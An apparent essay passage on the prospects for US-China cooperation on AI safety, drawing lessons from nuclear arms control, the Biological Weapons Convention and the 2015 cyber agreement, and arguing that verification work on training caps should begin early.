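There are good reasons to doubt that the United States and China will agree on anything demanding. Trump opposed global rules on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the US government tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the summit.

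Nuclear arms control is also in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest arms sales to Taiwan. States have counted missiles for half a century and now cannot agree to continue, so they may find it very hard to agree on limits for advanced AI, which they do not yet know how to measure.

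Past promises without inspections are not encouraging either. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

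Rivals can make agreements that serve them both without trusting or liking each other. In May 1972, President Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Less than three weeks later, in Moscow, he signed the first US-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons. Each side wanted to save money and to know what the other was building.

Similar interests exist now. Former American officials told Chow that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, and China presumably learns as much about the United States. The two governments already work together against online fraud, according to Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting. Neither wants an AI system to escape its makers' control, and neither wants to be drawn into a war by a third party's intrusion.

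These interests are strong enough to support hotlines, reports and perhaps joint rules on publishing dangerous models, which demand little of either state and leave an honest one no worse off if the other cheats. They provide much weaker support for a cap on training, because a state that stopped while its rival secretly continued could lose what it had hoped to protect. Governments that might one day want such a cap need to start work on verification before they reach political agreement, because the registers and trusted chips would take years to build, and every untracked chip sold in the meantime would make the first count less reliable.
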